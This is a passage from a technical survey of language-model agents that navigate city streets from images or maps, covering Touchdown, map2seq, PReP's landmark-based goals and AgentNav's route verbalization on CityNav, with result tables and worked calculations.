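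The memory also introduces errors. The agent has to estimate distances from single images, and on blank façades it can misjudge them by several metres. In one case it placed the next junction 4 m too far ahead. At a junction with several zebra crossings, it recorded individual stripes as separate landmarks, ended up with 12 "crosswalks" and no junction, and missed the turn. Adding random errors of about half a metre to the distance estimates lowered the Touchdown score by 4.1 points. In a small trial on a robot dog, the system completed one hand-designed outdoor route in 21 of 30 attempts.

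In *DaViNCi*, Xie, Wu and Lai (2026) compared agents on Touchdown and map2seq, and FLAME with Mem4Nav still had the best scores on both. They also trained and tested the same agents on four maps from a driving simulator, with routes mostly between 200 and 800 m long. FLAME with Mem4Nav was again the best agent, but it succeeded on only 29% to 41% of routes, depending on the map. The lower scores suggest that some of the progress on Touchdown and map2seq is specific to those datasets, although the new maps also differ in other ways. For example, three of them have more closely spaced nodes.

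### How much the images help

Schumann and Riezler trained versions of ORAR without images, without the junction type, and without either. The table gives each version's success rate in unseen areas.

| What ORAR received besides the directions | Touchdown (%) | map2seq (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Images and junction type | 14.9 | 30.3 |
| Junction type only | 9.5 | 30.5 |
| Images only | 4.3 | 7.1 |
| Neither | 2.8 | 5.5 |

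On map2seq, an agent that knew the junction type followed the directions just as well without images as with them. With no images, it counted junctions and turned where the directions specified. Without the junction type, the agent failed almost completely even with images, because it could not reliably tell from them that it had reached a junction.

The images did help on Touchdown, mainly with finding the initial heading. Schumann and Riezler split the task into finding that heading, choosing the right streets and stopping in the right place. They tested each part separately, with an oracle supplying the correct moves for the other two. In unseen areas, images raised success at finding the heading from 60.5% to 84.1%, lowered success at choosing streets from 57.9% to 52.4%, and barely affected stopping (34.0% to 35.2%).

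If success at each part were independent of the others, the agent with images would complete

$$0.841 \times 0.524 \times 0.352 \approx 0.155$$

of its routes, which is close to the actual 14.9%. Perfect stopping alone would raise this to about 44%. Stopping was thus the agent's biggest weakness, and it is the part that should depend most on recognising a particular door or bench.

In familiar streets, images raised ORAR's success rate on Touchdown from 13.3% to 29.1%. Much of this gain disappeared in a new district, so the agent had probably learned what particular corners look like. It also made little use of the landmarks in the text. Hiding the words for objects in the directions hardly changed the success rate, while hiding words such as "left" and "right" clearly lowered it.

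These results come from an agent with a fairly basic image model, and better recognition helps. VELMA's success rate on unseen Touchdown routes was 15.0% without landmark sentences, 20.8% with a standard CLIP model and 23.4% with a stronger one. On map2seq, the same changes raised it less, from 37.8% to 39.2% and then 41.3%. Pre-training on driving videos also helped in unseen areas, adding 2.5 points on Touchdown in *VLN-Video* (2024).

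The difference between the datasets appeared again when Xu and colleagues gave ORAR a narrower view of each street. Its success rate fell from 29.6% to 21.3% on Touchdown but stayed at about 48% on map2seq. A high score on map2seq is therefore weak evidence that an agent can see well. Touchdown is a better test of vision, mainly because the agent needs to look around to find its initial heading.

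### Landmarks supplied as text

In *GROKE*, Shami, Dey and colleagues (2026) removed images and used a much stronger language model, Gemini 3 Pro. They wanted to judge whether directions are clear by testing whether an agent can follow them when poor vision isn't holding it back. The agent gets its surroundings from OpenStreetMap, a free online map. At each step, the code lists the nodes ahead as far as the next junction, the streets that leave that junction, and any landmarks mentioned in the directions that are within 50 m of this path. It gives each landmark's distance and whether it is ahead, behind, to the left or to the right. The agent also receives its current node and heading, so it does not need to localise itself.

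In a first call, the model splits the directions into simple goals, such as going straight to the bank or turning left. In later calls, it works through these goals one at a time. The agent succeeded on 74 of 100 map2seq routes this way, compared with 51 when the model received the directions whole. The format of the map had a larger effect. In an earlier round on the same routes, the agent succeeded on 63% with a structured list of nodes and landmarks but only 10% with a grid of characters that resembled a drawn map. On the grid, it often chose cells that contained no street.

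In the main test, which used 700 map2seq routes from each area, the agent stopped within 25 m of the goal on 66.4% of routes in the area that other researchers use for training and 63.3% in the unseen area. Gemini was not trained on the routes in either area. In the first area, the agent finished an average of 56.8 m from the goal, 68.5% less than the 180.6 m of the best simple baseline. That baseline only picks out phrases such as "turn left" and follows them mechanically. It succeeded on 18.0% of routes, and an agent that moved at random succeeded on 4.4%. The comparison therefore shows that understanding the directions helps a great deal, but not that text works better than images. The results are also difficult to compare with VELMA's, because stopping within 25 m of the goal is easier than stopping within one neighbouring node.

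People who followed the same directions in Street View succeeded on 86% and 84% of the routes. The agent fell well short even though it received text descriptions of the landmarks and junctions ahead, so better landmark recognition alone would probably not bring agents up to human level. Shami and colleagues examined 37 failures from the earlier round. In 17, the model failed to connect a landmark in the directions with the information it had received. In six, it miscounted, for example when looking for the third traffic light. Vague directions or errors in the dataset caused five.

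Stopping was again a problem. In the main test, the agent came within 25 m of the goal at some point on 78% of routes in each area, so on 12% to 15% of routes it reached the right place and then walked on. In one case, the directions were to stop just before a junction, with a bus stop on the far corner mentioned as a check. The agent mistook the bus stop for the destination and crossed the junction to reach it.

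## Reaching a goal described by its distance from landmarks

In 2024, Zeng and colleagues told their agent only where its destination lay in relation to a few well-known buildings, for example 300 m north-east of a named tower. With no written directions or map, the agent had to spot the tower on the skyline, work out where the destination was, and plan its own route there. StreetLearn also described goals by their distance from landmarks, but its agent never had to recognise the landmarks.

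The researchers named their agent PReP, after its three stages: perceive, reflect and plan. A small open multimodal model, LLaVA-7B, processes the street images and describes any landmarks in words and numbers. GPT-4-turbo handles the other two stages using these descriptions. Both models are now badly out of date, but the experiment is still useful because they tested the stages separately.

### Four business districts

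The test areas are the business districts of Beijing, Shanghai, New York and Paris, each a few kilometres across. Each street graph has between 1,038 and 1,141 nodes, 50 m apart. The agent can use ten landmarks each in Beijing and New York and six each in Shanghai and Paris, including the Oriental Pearl Tower and the Eiffel Tower. The street images tilt upwards by 20°, which should bring more tall buildings into view.

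The agent attempts 100 tasks in each city. The shortest route to the goal averages 1.5 km, or 30 moves. The agent fails a task if it takes more than 2.5 times the minimum number of moves, so it can make up to 75 moves on an average route.

Nodes have only 2.2 to 2.4 exits on average, so an agent that picks exits at random keeps undoing its own moves and has almost no chance of reaching the goal. After 75 random moves along a single street, it would typically be fewer than nine nodes, or about 430 m, from its starting point.

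### From the tower to the destination

Suppose the tower is 650 m due north of the agent and the goal is 300 m north-east of the tower. Going 300 m north-east means going about 212 m north and 212 m east, since $300 \times \sin 45° \approx 212$. The goal is therefore 650 + 212 = 862 m north of the agent and 212 m east of it. Its distance and its bearing, measured clockwise from north, are

$$\sqrt{862^2 + 212^2} \approx 890 \text{ m}, \qquad \arctan\left(\frac{212}{862}\right) \approx 14°.$$

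Suppose the agent underestimates the distance to the tower by 30%, putting it at 455 m. The goal then appears to be 667 m north and 212 m east, which is 700 m away at a bearing of about 18°. This distance is 190 m too short, but the bearing is off by only 4°. At a junction where the streets leave at right angles, an error of 4° will hardly ever change which street looks best. The same 30% error also shrinks in metres as the agent approaches the tower, from 195 m at the start to 30 m when the tower is 100 m away.

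Rough distance estimates do more harm when the goal lies between the agent and the landmark. Suppose the agent is 400 m south of the tower and the goal is 300 m south of the tower, 100 m straight ahead of the agent. With the same 30% error, the agent places the tower 280 m away and the goal 20 m behind itself, so it would turn round and walk away from the goal.

A second landmark could prevent this. If the agent has the goal's position relative to two landmarks, it can work out where the landmarks are relative to each other. It can then find its own position from the compass directions to both, without estimating distance, unless it is in a straight line with them. PReP instead uses LLaVA to estimate distance.

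An error of 30% in estimating distance is realistic for many models, though the best have improved. In *Seeking in Space* (2026), 20 of 23 models tended to underestimate distances, but GPT-6.1 Sol's typical estimate was only about 5% too short when it received all the views it needed. In *DM-KG* (2026), GPT-5.4's distance estimates were off by 37% on average, or 31% with extra depth information.

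Models judge directions better than distances. In *CityToolVQA* (2026), which tested models on low-altitude aerial views of cities, Qwen3.6-27B correctly answered 56.1% of questions that asked for a clock-face direction, but only 7.3% of those that asked it to estimate the distance between two objects. Distance errors matter less in the geometry above, because the agent mostly needs the direction.

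### How PReP chooses a move

For each landmark, LLaVA answers up to three questions about the image: whether the landmark is visible, where in the picture it is, and how far away it is. The answer to the second question is a rectangle around the building. In one of the researchers' sample prompts, the centre of the rectangle is 61.3% of the way across the picture. The picture covers 90° from side to side, so the building lies

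$$\arctan(2 \times 0.613 - 1) \approx 13°$$

to the right of the direction in which the camera faces. The building is only about 48 pixels wide in an image of 1,024 pixels, and LLaVA puts it at 1,600 m.

The sighting gives an estimate of where the goal is, as in the tower example, and GPT-4-turbo compares it with earlier estimates. In another sample, the agent is at (22, 17) on a grid whose first number increases to the east and whose second increases to the north. Its three earlier estimates put the goal at (54, −26), (58, −25) and (19, −24). The latest puts it 22 steps due south, at (22, −5). GPT-4-turbo rejects (19, −24) and (22, −5) as outliers, averages the other two and settles on (56, −26). By this average, the goal is 34 steps east and 43 steps south of the agent, so the agent plans to go south-east, although the latest sighting put the goal due south.

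Remembering the goal's coordinates lets the agent keep going when no landmark is in view, because it can subtract its present coordinates from them. It also lets the agent discard a bad estimate. In the sample, however, GPT-4-turbo's choice is partly a guess. Two estimates agree closely, but the two it rejected also agree that the goal is almost due south of the agent.

In the planning stage, GPT-4-turbo writes a short list of sub-goals and decides at every node whether to revise it. The plan in the sample is to go south through unvisited streets, continue south as long as possible and then turn east. The agent's node has exits only to the north, where it has just been, and to the south, so it goes south.

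In a longer example, the agent thought the goal was to the east but found no street going that way, so it planned to go north-east first and then turn east or south-east. Later it lost sight of all landmarks and relied on its remembered estimates. When it saw from its list of past moves that it had drifted off course, it turned back and reached the goal.

Each turn takes about 12 seconds, most of it spent waiting for LLaVA's answers. A pedestrian needs roughly 36 seconds to walk 50 m, so even this 2024 system could in principle have kept up with someone walking.

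### Teaching a model 32 buildings

LLaVA could not do the first stage without training. The researchers collected 250 images of each of the 32 landmarks, marked the building in every image by hand, and turned the marked images into about 30,000 questions and answers. They used 80% of the images for training and the rest for testing. Training took three hours on one graphics processor.

| | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
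|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LLaVA | 18.7 | 5.8 | 93.5 |
| Fine-tuned LLaVA | 99.8 | 98.7 | 97.0 |

Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of visible landmarks that the model reports. The untrained model found nearly every landmark because it answered "yes" to nearly everything, but about 94 of every 100 landmarks it reported weren't there.

Precision and recall show the size of the improvement much more clearly than accuracy does. The three figures for the untrained model are consistent with each other only if the landmark was present in about 5% of the test questions, and a model that always answered "no" would then be about 95% accurate.

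The training made LLaVA good at recognising these particular buildings. The test images were new photographs, but they showed the same 32 landmarks, and some of the images came from street-view services. An agent in a fifth city would have needed new labelled pictures. LLaVA's distance estimates were still rough after training, although Zeng and colleagues found them good enough for navigation.

Newer models recognise many landmarks without special training. *Tanawpamana* (2026) tested models on heritage sites in the Philippines, and all of them scored at least 90% on the easier recognition questions. When the incorrect options were sites of the same kind, scores ranged from 58.5% to 92.9%. A current agent might therefore manage without the fine-tuning, although a tower 48 pixels wide is harder to recognise than a heritage site in a photograph.

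### How often it arrived

The table gives success rates for the full agent, versions with one or more parts changed, and two baselines that choose moves without a language model.

| Version | Beijing (%) | Shanghai (%) | New York (%) | Paris (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PReP | 66 | 51 | 47 | 49 |
| Without planning | 56 | 46 | 41 | 42 |
| Without reflection | 47 | 27 | 20 | 18 |
| Without either | 41 | 25 | 8 | 11 |
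| Untrained LLaVA | 18 | 27 | 18 | 16 |
| Oracle perception | 70 | 54 | 52 | 53 |
| Reinforcement learning | 13 | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Random moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The agent did not take very direct routes, whether or not it reached the goal. It needed about 1.5 times the minimum number of moves, and its SPL was 48% in Beijing and between 33% and 39% elsewhere. Its success rate hardly declined as the distance to the goal increased to 2 km, possibly in part because the budget grows with distance, which gives the agent more room to explore on long routes.

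With 100 tasks per city, each success rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The differences between Shanghai, New York and Paris are therefore too small to interpret, and Zeng and colleagues warn that the small test set may make the results fluctuate. PReP did worse when Dalal and colleagues retested it with GPT-4.1 on routes without landmark descriptions, reaching 39% of goals in New York and 5% in Tokyo.

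Reflection raised success much more than planning did. Averaged over the four cities, the version with neither stage succeeded in 21% of tasks. Planning alone raised this to 28%, reflection alone to 46%, and both together to 53%. Reflection helped least in Beijing, where landmarks were easiest to see. Adding it alone raised success by 15 points there, compared with 33 in New York and 31 in Paris. An agent that can see a landmark from half the nodes can take a new bearing, so it has less need to remember its last one than an agent that rarely sees a landmark.

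Six other ways of prompting GPT-4-turbo, all using the same landmark reports, didn't make up for this. They included chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason step by step) and having the model write its plan as computer code. The best results were 47% in Beijing and 28% in the other cities.

The reinforcement-learning baseline is weak. Zeng and colleagues adapted it from StreetLearn and trained it for one million steps, whereas Mirowski and colleagues trained theirs for a billion. The baseline's success rates of 8% to 13% show that a language model needs far less experience of the streets, but they are little evidence of how well reinforcement learning would do with a full training run.

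### When landmarks are in view

Zeng and colleagues also compared the agent's success with the share of nodes on its path from which it could see a landmark. Success rose steeply with this share and levelled off at about 40%. In Beijing the agent could identify a landmark from about half of all nodes, while in the other cities the share could fall below 20%. The researchers think this explains why PReP did best in Beijing.

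A plateau makes sense for an agent that remembers where it has been. One accurate sighting can place the goal on the grid, so further sightings mainly average out errors. Once the agent gets a new estimate every two or three nodes, more frequent estimates add little.

The curve may exaggerate how much visibility matters. Wide, straight avenues offer long views and are also easier to navigate, so some of the difference may come from the streets themselves. Getting lost may also reduce visibility, since the share depends on the path the agent took and an agent lost among narrow side streets will see fewer towers. Separating these effects would require hiding landmarks at random on the same routes and measuring how much success falls.

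### What perfect perception would add

In the oracle condition, the researchers replaced LLaVA's estimates with the true directions and distances. This raised success by only three to five points per city, or four on average. If the two sets of runs were independent, chance could easily produce a four-point difference over 400 tasks, and the true gain could be anywhere from zero to about 11 points.

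Perception is still essential. When the agent used LLaVA without fine-tuning, its success rate was 24 to 48 points lower than with the fine-tuned model, because most of the buildings it steered by weren't there. But once the agent could recognise its landmarks reliably, estimating their positions more precisely made little difference, as the geometry of the tower example suggests.

Most of the remaining failures must have another cause, because full PReP failed in an average of 47% of tasks and the oracle version still failed in 43%. Some of these failures probably happened because no landmark was in view, which better estimates of visible landmarks would not fix. In Beijing, though, the agent saw landmarks from about half the nodes, more than the 40% at which success levels off, and the oracle version still failed in 30% of tasks. Poor route-finding, including poor use of remembered estimates,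 therefore seems to have caused many more failures than misjudged directions and distances did.

Results with other language models support this reading. PReP reached 33% of goals in Beijing and 10% to 17% elsewhere when it used the same fine-tuned LLaVA but replaced GPT-4-turbo with GPT-3.5-turbo. A small open model, LLaMA3-8B, did about as well as GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers then trained LLaMA3-8B on GPT-4-turbo's successful runs, always from a different city than the one they tested it in, and its average success rose from 20% to 33%. Since it had not trained on the test streets, it must have learned something more general about how to use the estimates.

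In one sample from the chain-of-thought baseline, GPT-4-turbo made basic errors about direction. The agent is at (0, 0) and the goal is 51 steps south and 51 steps east. The only exits lead north-east and south-west. They are equally good, because each takes the agent one step closer on one axis and one step further away on the other. GPT-4-turbo wrote that going north-east would lead away from the goal because it increases both coordinates, although the goal lies to the east. It then wrote that going south-west would take the agent further from the goal in latitude and closer in longitude, when the reverse is true. The errors did no harm here because the exits were equivalent, but they could send the agent the wrong way at another junction.

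### The coordinates in the prompt

PReP navigates without GPS, but the prompts that Zeng and colleagues published give it exact dead reckoning, even in the version without reflection or planning.

The grid seems to be slightly distorted. In the sample, every move north-east adds one to both coordinates, as if the agent had gone 50 m north and 50 m east, a diagonal of about 71 m. But the nodes are only 50 m apart, so after the sample's four consecutive north-east moves, the coordinates would place the agent about 80 m too far along. These errors are small compared with those in LLaVA's distance estimates, and they don't accumulate through missed turns or a faulty sense of direction.

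Reflection depends on these coordinates. To average estimates made at different corners, the agent must put them on the same map, which requires knowing the distance and direction between the corners. On a real street, an agent would need a compass and a way to measure how far it had walked, and small errors would add up. For example, a constant compass error of 10° would put its estimated position about 260 m off after 1.5 km.

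Current multimodal models do not seem able to supply this from images alone. *KilometerVision* (Mahendran, King and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on videos of city walks up to ten minutes long, or about 1 km at a normal pace. In one task, the model is given the camera's starting direction and must work out its final direction. In another, it must decide whether a pictured place appeared in the video and how far that place is, in a straight line, from where the walk ended. The models relied almost entirely on recognising images and matching text rather than tracking the walker's movement. A newer model could probably replace LLaVA in finding the tower, but the agent would still need the simulator's coordinates, or a good substitute, to remember where the tower was after turning a few corners.

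## Using what the model already knows about a city

Zeng and colleagues told PReP where its goal was relative to a few towers, and their simulator supplied the agent's current position. In *City Navigation in the Wild*, an earlier version of *Can MLLMs Find Their Way in a City?*, Dalal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) withheld both. Their agent gets only the name of a destination, such as Grand Central Terminal, and the views at each junction. The model has to rely on its training for everything else, including where Grand Central is and which streets lead there.

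The researchers call their benchmark CityNav and their agent AgentNav. (An unrelated aerial benchmark, also named *CityNav* (2025), contains 32,637 routes that people demonstrated in 3D models of Cambridge and Birmingham.) The researchers conclude that multimodal models know a lot about real cities and can use that knowledge to navigate. Their results support this much better for New York than for the other three cities they tested.

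### A hundred routes in each of four cities

Dalal and colleagues chose cities that differ in language and street layout, and prepared 100 routes in each.

| City | Average route (km) | Decision points per route | Features that affect navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 1.8 | 44 | Regular grid, many street signs |
| São Paulo | 2.0 | 55 | Irregular blocks, signs in Portuguese |
| Vienna | 2.1 | 60 | Rails that block the way, signs in German |
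| Tokyo | 1.9 | 80 | Narrow alleys with short views, signs in Japanese |

To find starting points, a program crawled outwards from a seed node, presumably at the destination, until it had reached a set straight-line distance. At each junction it chose street $i$ with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{\cos(\theta_i)/T}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\theta_k)/T}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the street and the direction away from the seed. When $T$ is large, all streets are about equally likely. The program lowered $T$ as it got farther out. At $T = 0.5$, a street that leads directly away is about seven times as likely as one at right angles. This method scatters the starting points and makes it very likely that the agent can walk from each of them to the goal.

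At every junction the agent receives one image per exit, tilted upwards by 30° to show more of the façades and skyline. Each image comes with a compass label and an exact bearing, such as "East (118°)". The agent sees nothing between junctions. A run ends when the agent crosses the boundary of the destination, makes 150 decisions or passes through 2,000 nodes.

### Verbalization of path

AgentNav's main idea is a prompt change called verbalization of path. Before choosing an exit, the model has to write down the destination's exact location, its own estimated location, and walking directions between them.

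At every third decision, the agent's code asks the same model in a separate call to estimate the agent's location, and adds the answer to the prompt. The researchers say they left gaps between these calls to test whether the agent could cope with a slightly outdated position. They also report that separating localisation from the choice of exit improved performance, but give no figures.

Dalal and colleagues illustrate one decision on a route to One World Trade Center. The agent had noted at the previous junction that it was on Broadway near Howard Street, heading south. The new images showed heavy traffic, a cross-hatched box on the road and a building with "The First National City Bank of New York" carved into it. The model concluded from these clues that it was at Broadway and Canal Street.

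The agent then wrote the destination's address, 285 Fulton Street, and planned to go straight down Broadway past eleven streets, which it named, and turn right at Vesey Street. If something blocked the way, the agent would keep going south on Broadway or Church Street and turn west later. One exit was labelled south, which matched the plan, so the agent took it and updated its note.

The agent has in effect written its own directions, like those annotators wrote for Touchdown. It can use each side street they name to check that it is still on course, as the people Lynch interviewed used local landmarks. Touchdown's directions stop being useful after a wrong turn, but AgentNav's model writes new ones at the next junction.

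### A short memory

A run can include 150 decisions with several images each, so keeping everything in the prompt would take a lot of compute. AgentNav keeps only text: the model's own note, a list of past moves and a record of earlier visits.

At step $t$ the model receives the images $o_t$ and its previous note $m_{t-1}$, and returns a move $a_t$ and a new note:

$$(a_t, m_t) = \pi(o_t, m_{t-1}).$$

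The researchers call this Markovian memory. In a Markov process, the present state contains everything from the past that matters for the future. The note only approximates this, because if the model doesn't write down that it passed a railway bridge, it cannot go back to the image later.

The agent's code supplies the list of moves and the record of visits, which includes the exits the agent previously chose at the same junction. If the agent has already gone west from a junction several times without getting closer, the record should make it more likely to try another exit.

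### Results in four cities

The table gives success rates in per cent, first for the plain model and then for the same model in AgentNav.

| Model | New York | Tokyo | Vienna | São Paulo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54 → 94 | 10 → 30 | 11 → 56 | 7 → 29 |
| o3 | 48 → 95 | 7 → 27 | 9 → 38 | 6 → 24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15 → 92 | 5 → 17 | 2 → 32 | 5 → 22 |
| GPT-4o | 13 → 88 | 4 → 14 | 4 → 26 | 3 → 20 |
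| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12 → 73 | 8 → 17 | 1 → 17 | 5 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 7 → 32 | 2 → 12 | 0 → 12 | 2 → 9 |

Success rose for every model in every city. GPT-4.1 made the largest gain, in New York, which brought it almost level with GPT-5. It evidently had most of the knowledge it needed but did not use it without the right prompt. GPT-5 and o3 reason at length before they answer, so they may have worked out something like a route by themselves. That would explain why they did so much better as plain models.

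Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained far less in New York, possibly because it had less knowledge of the city for the prompt to draw out. This smaller model may also have been worse at reading the images or following the plan.

Success rates are safer evidence here than SPL. SPL cannot exceed the success rate, yet it does in seven pairs of figures for plain models and in one for a reflection baseline in Vienna, which has a success rate of 3% and an SPL of 0.042. None of AgentNav's own pairs has this error, but the researchers presumably calculated them in the same way.

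### What each part contributes

Dalal and colleagues added the parts of AgentNav one after another, using GPT-4.1 in New York.

| Version | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4.1 | 15 |
| Adding the note | 23 |
| Adding the list of moves | 29 |
| Adding the record of visits | 35 |
| Adding the destination's location | 66 |
| Adding its own location and walking directions (full AgentNav) | 92 |

Each of the three memory gains is between six and eight points, which could be due to chance with 100 routes. Their combined gain of 20 points is more reliable.

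Writing down the destination's location added 31 points, although it gave the model no new information. This is probably because each word a language model produces depends on the words before it, so an address at the start of the answer influences the reasoning that follows. If the model doesn't write the address down, it may never use it when choosing between two streets.

The last step added another 26 points, but the agent started writing both its own location and walking directions, so the experiment does not show which change mattered more. Replacing the model's estimated location with the true location would have helped separate the two effects, much as Zeng and colleagues did with their oracle for landmark perception.

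The researchers did not repeat this analysis in other cities. GPT-4.1 gained 17 points from the whole of AgentNav in São Paulo and 12 in Tokyo, both less than it gained from memory alone in New York. Much of the improvement in these two cities could therefore come from memory, with verbalization of path adding little.

### Other methods did much worse in New York

The next table compares AgentNav with other methods, all using GPT-4.1 as the agent's model. In self-reflection, a model reviews the agent's first answer and revises it. GEPA improves prompts by having a language model review earlier attempts and rewrite the instructions.

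| Method | New York (%) | Tokyo (%) | Vienna (%) | São Paulo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 21 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Self-reflection by GPT-4.1 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Self-reflection by GPT-5 | 22 | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| GEPA | 37 | 10 | 5 | 17 |
| PReP | 39 | 5 | 5 | 22 |
| AgentNav | 92 | 17 | 32 | 22 |

Self-reflection hardly helped in New York, even with GPT-5 as the reviewer. PReP's reflection stage helped much more in its original tests, probably because it compares sightings from different corners, which adds new evidence. A reviewer that only rereads the agent's answer has much less evidence to use.

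GEPA's prompt forbids the model to depend on "hardcoded" knowledge of cities, neighbourhoods or paths. It allows general reasoning, for example that large stations tend to be central, but discourages the detailed recall that AgentNav prompts for. GEPA's 37% is therefore weak evidence of what automatic prompt improvement could achieve if the prompt encouraged such recall.

Even without its usual landmark descriptions, PReP matched AgentNav in São Paulo. In New York it did about as well as GPT-4.1 with AgentNav's memory but without verbalization of path, a setup that reached 35%.

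Dalal and colleagues also wrote seven rival prompts, which scored between 19 and 30 in New York. They combined techniques such as rating confidence, eliminating bad options and dividing the work among specialised agents. Three prompts included an estimate of the agent's position, and two of those also asked for the rough compass direction of the goal. These two scored 23 and 30. The agent apparently needs more than a position and a direction to reach its goal reliably, and it may also need a route made of named streets.

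The rival prompts also have flaws. The best-scoring one requires at least 1,000 words of reasoning at every junction, followed by 500 words on why that reasoning is wrong. It also tells the model that it cannot know which option is correct. Another prioritizes unexplored streets over the general direction of the goal, so it can send the agent away from a destination whose location the model knows. A short prompt that asked for the goal's address and direction but not for a route would have made a fairer comparison.

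### Why 83% accuracy is enough in New York

Dalal and colleagues also report decision accuracy, the share of decisions that shorten the remaining walking distance to the destination. AgentNav with GPT-5 scored 83% in New York. At that accuracy, an agent on a route with 44 decision points would arrive only $0.83^{44} \approx 0.03\%$ of the time if a single mistake ended the run.

But mistakes in CityNav only cost time. Suppose that every correct decision brings the agent one decision point closer to the goal and every wrong one takes it one farther away. If a share $p$ of decisions are correct, average progress per decision is

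$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1.$$

An agent that chooses correctly 83% of the time and has to undo each wrong decision advances by an average of 0.83 − 0.17 = 0.66 decision points per decision. A route of 44 decision points therefore takes about 44/0.66 ≈ 67 decisions, including around eleven wrong ones and the eleven that undo them. This leaves more than half of the agent's 150-decision budget. For GPT-4.1, which was 75% accurate in AgentNav, the same calculation gives about 87 decisions.

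This also explains why AgentNav often succeeds when agents such as VELMA usually don't. Those agents must keep to a single route, while AgentNav can turn back or take the next parallel street.

The same model gives the minimum accuracy an agent needs to finish an average route in 150 decisions. If the route has $L$ decision points, correct decisions must outnumber wrong ones by $L$, so accuracy must be at least $\frac{1}{2}(1 + L/150)$. The table compares this minimum with GPT-5's results in AgentNav.

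| City | Accuracy needed (%) | Accuracy achieved (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 65 | 83 | 94 |
| São Paulo | 68 | 49 | 29 |
| Vienna | 70 | 55 | 56 |
| Tokyo | 77 | 55 | 30 |

Outside New York, the model predicts almost no arrivals. In Vienna, where the agent's accuracy was 55%, it predicts that the agent would get only about 15 decision points closer to its goal in 150 decisions. An average route there has 60 decision points, yet the agent reached its goal in more than half of its runs.

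Part of the explanation is that the average pools decisions from very different runs. Suppose one run succeeds with 57 correct decisions out of 70, while another goes in circles and gets 75 out of 150 right. Half the runs succeed, but overall accuracy is only 60%, because the failed run contributes more than twice as many decisions. Plain GPT-5 in New York shows a similar pattern, with 56% accuracy and 54% success. More surprisingly, PReP succeeded in more than twice as many New York runs as plain GPT-4.1, even though its decision accuracy was lower, 36% against 42%.

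Mixed runs cannot explain everything in Vienna. For 56% of runs to cover 60 decision points while overall accuracy stays at 55%, the average failed run would have to end more than 40 decision points farther from the goal than it started. Two of the model's assumptions are probably wrong there:

- Streets differ in length. One correct decision along a long avenue can make up for several wrong turns into short side streets.
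- Routes differ in length too. The agent probably succeeded more often on the shorter ones, which need less accuracy than the average route.

Decision accuracy may also be too low in some places. It is based on the walking distance that Google's software calculates, but the agent can only use connections in the Street View graph. If a footpath is missing from that graph, the agent may have to walk away from the goal to get round the gap, and each step of that detour counts as a wrong decision.

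### What makes New York easier

Dalal and colleagues attribute some of the failures in Tokyo to signs in Kanji, the Chinese characters used in Japanese writing, which they think make it harder for the model to work out where it is. In one example, the agent gets stuck in a loop. But GPT-5 did no better in São Paulo than in Tokyo, even though São Paulo's signs use the Latin alphabet and its routes average 25 fewer decision points. So script can't be the main reason all three cities are harder than New York.

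Street layout is a more likely explanation. In a regular grid, two of the four exits from a junction usually bring the agent closer to its goal. If the goal is ten blocks south and four blocks east, there are 1,001 shortest routes. After a wrong turn, the next street often leads in the right direction too. In an irregular network, there may be only one good exit, and a railway can turn a small mistake into a long detour.

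A numbered grid also makes it much easier for the agent to work out where it is. In one sample prompt, the agent is at Ninth Avenue and West 57th Street and has to reach Grand Central Terminal, which is on 42nd Street. It can tell from the street numbers alone that it must go 15 streets south, and it can update its position with every sign it reads along the way. This task is much easier than working out where a photo was taken, because the destination's name reveals the city and a legible sign can reveal the street.

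Compass labels work well in a city with a grid like Manhattan's. In the same prompt, the exit labelled "North" has a bearing of 29° because the grid is tilted clockwise. New Yorkers also call this direction north, so an instruction such as "go south on Ninth Avenue" matches one of the labels. In a sample from Tokyo, two of three exits are labelled "North", with bearings of 32° and 39°, so an instruction to go north would not tell the agent which one to take. Most streets in Tokyo also have no names, which makes it hard to write down a route.

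New York may also be better documented. The web contains a lot of English text about Manhattan's streets, and the models may have learned less about the back streets of São Paulo. Comparing these four cities cannot separate the effect of documentation from that of layout, because New York has the advantage in both. It would help to test London, which has irregular streets and plenty of English text about them, and a less well-known city with a regular grid.

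The limit of 150 decisions is also tighter outside New York. It is 3.4 times the number of decision points on an average route in New York, but only 2.5 times in Vienna and 1.9 times in Tokyo. GPT-5's SPL divided by its success rate, which roughly measures how direct its successful routes were, is 0.76 in New York, 0.40 in Vienna and 0.54 in Tokyo. At those rates, an average route in Vienna or Tokyo would take almost all of the 150 decisions. If the SPL figures are correct, some runs probably failed because they reached the limit, and a higher limit would have raised the success rate.

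### Does the agent know where it is?

AgentNav writes down its location at every junction, but Dalal and colleagues do not report how often it was right. Their published prompts suggest that the estimates can be poor. Three of the rival prompts seem to show the same starting junction. The goal is the Empire State Building each time, and the exits have identical bearings of 22°, 299° and 119°. Yet the estimated positions are different:

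- Columbia Street near Cherry Street
- Cherry Street and Rutgers Street
- Grand Street and Columbia Street

If this is the same junction, at most one of the three can be right. The third has the best evidence, because the model cites legible signs for both streets. For the other two, it cites residential towers it claims to recognise. In the sample prompt for AgentNav itself, the model names an exact junction, but the space for evidence is empty.

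The disagreement would do little harm at this stage. All three places are in the same part of Manhattan, far south of the Empire State Building, so the agent should head north in any case. It can then correct its position when it reads a sign.

A wrong position estimate does more harm when the agent finds no sign to correct it. Dalal and colleagues observed that AgentNav sometimes sticks to its original plan even when new views contradict it. The note may contribute, because it carries the plan from one junction to the next, and the model may then treat an early guess as fact.

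### Help from the simulator

AgentNav's code recognises junctions the agent has already visited, so the agent does not have to. The visit record accounted for only six points in the New York analysis, but it may matter more in cities where the agent often walks in loops.

The agent apparently doesn't have to recognise its destination either. It must reply with one of the available exits and has no option to stop, so the simulator seems to end the run when the agent crosses the destination's boundary. The agent therefore doesn't have to decide when to stop, which agents with written directions often got wrong. AgentNav's 94% success rate in New York shows that it can get to a famous place, but not that it would know it had arrived.

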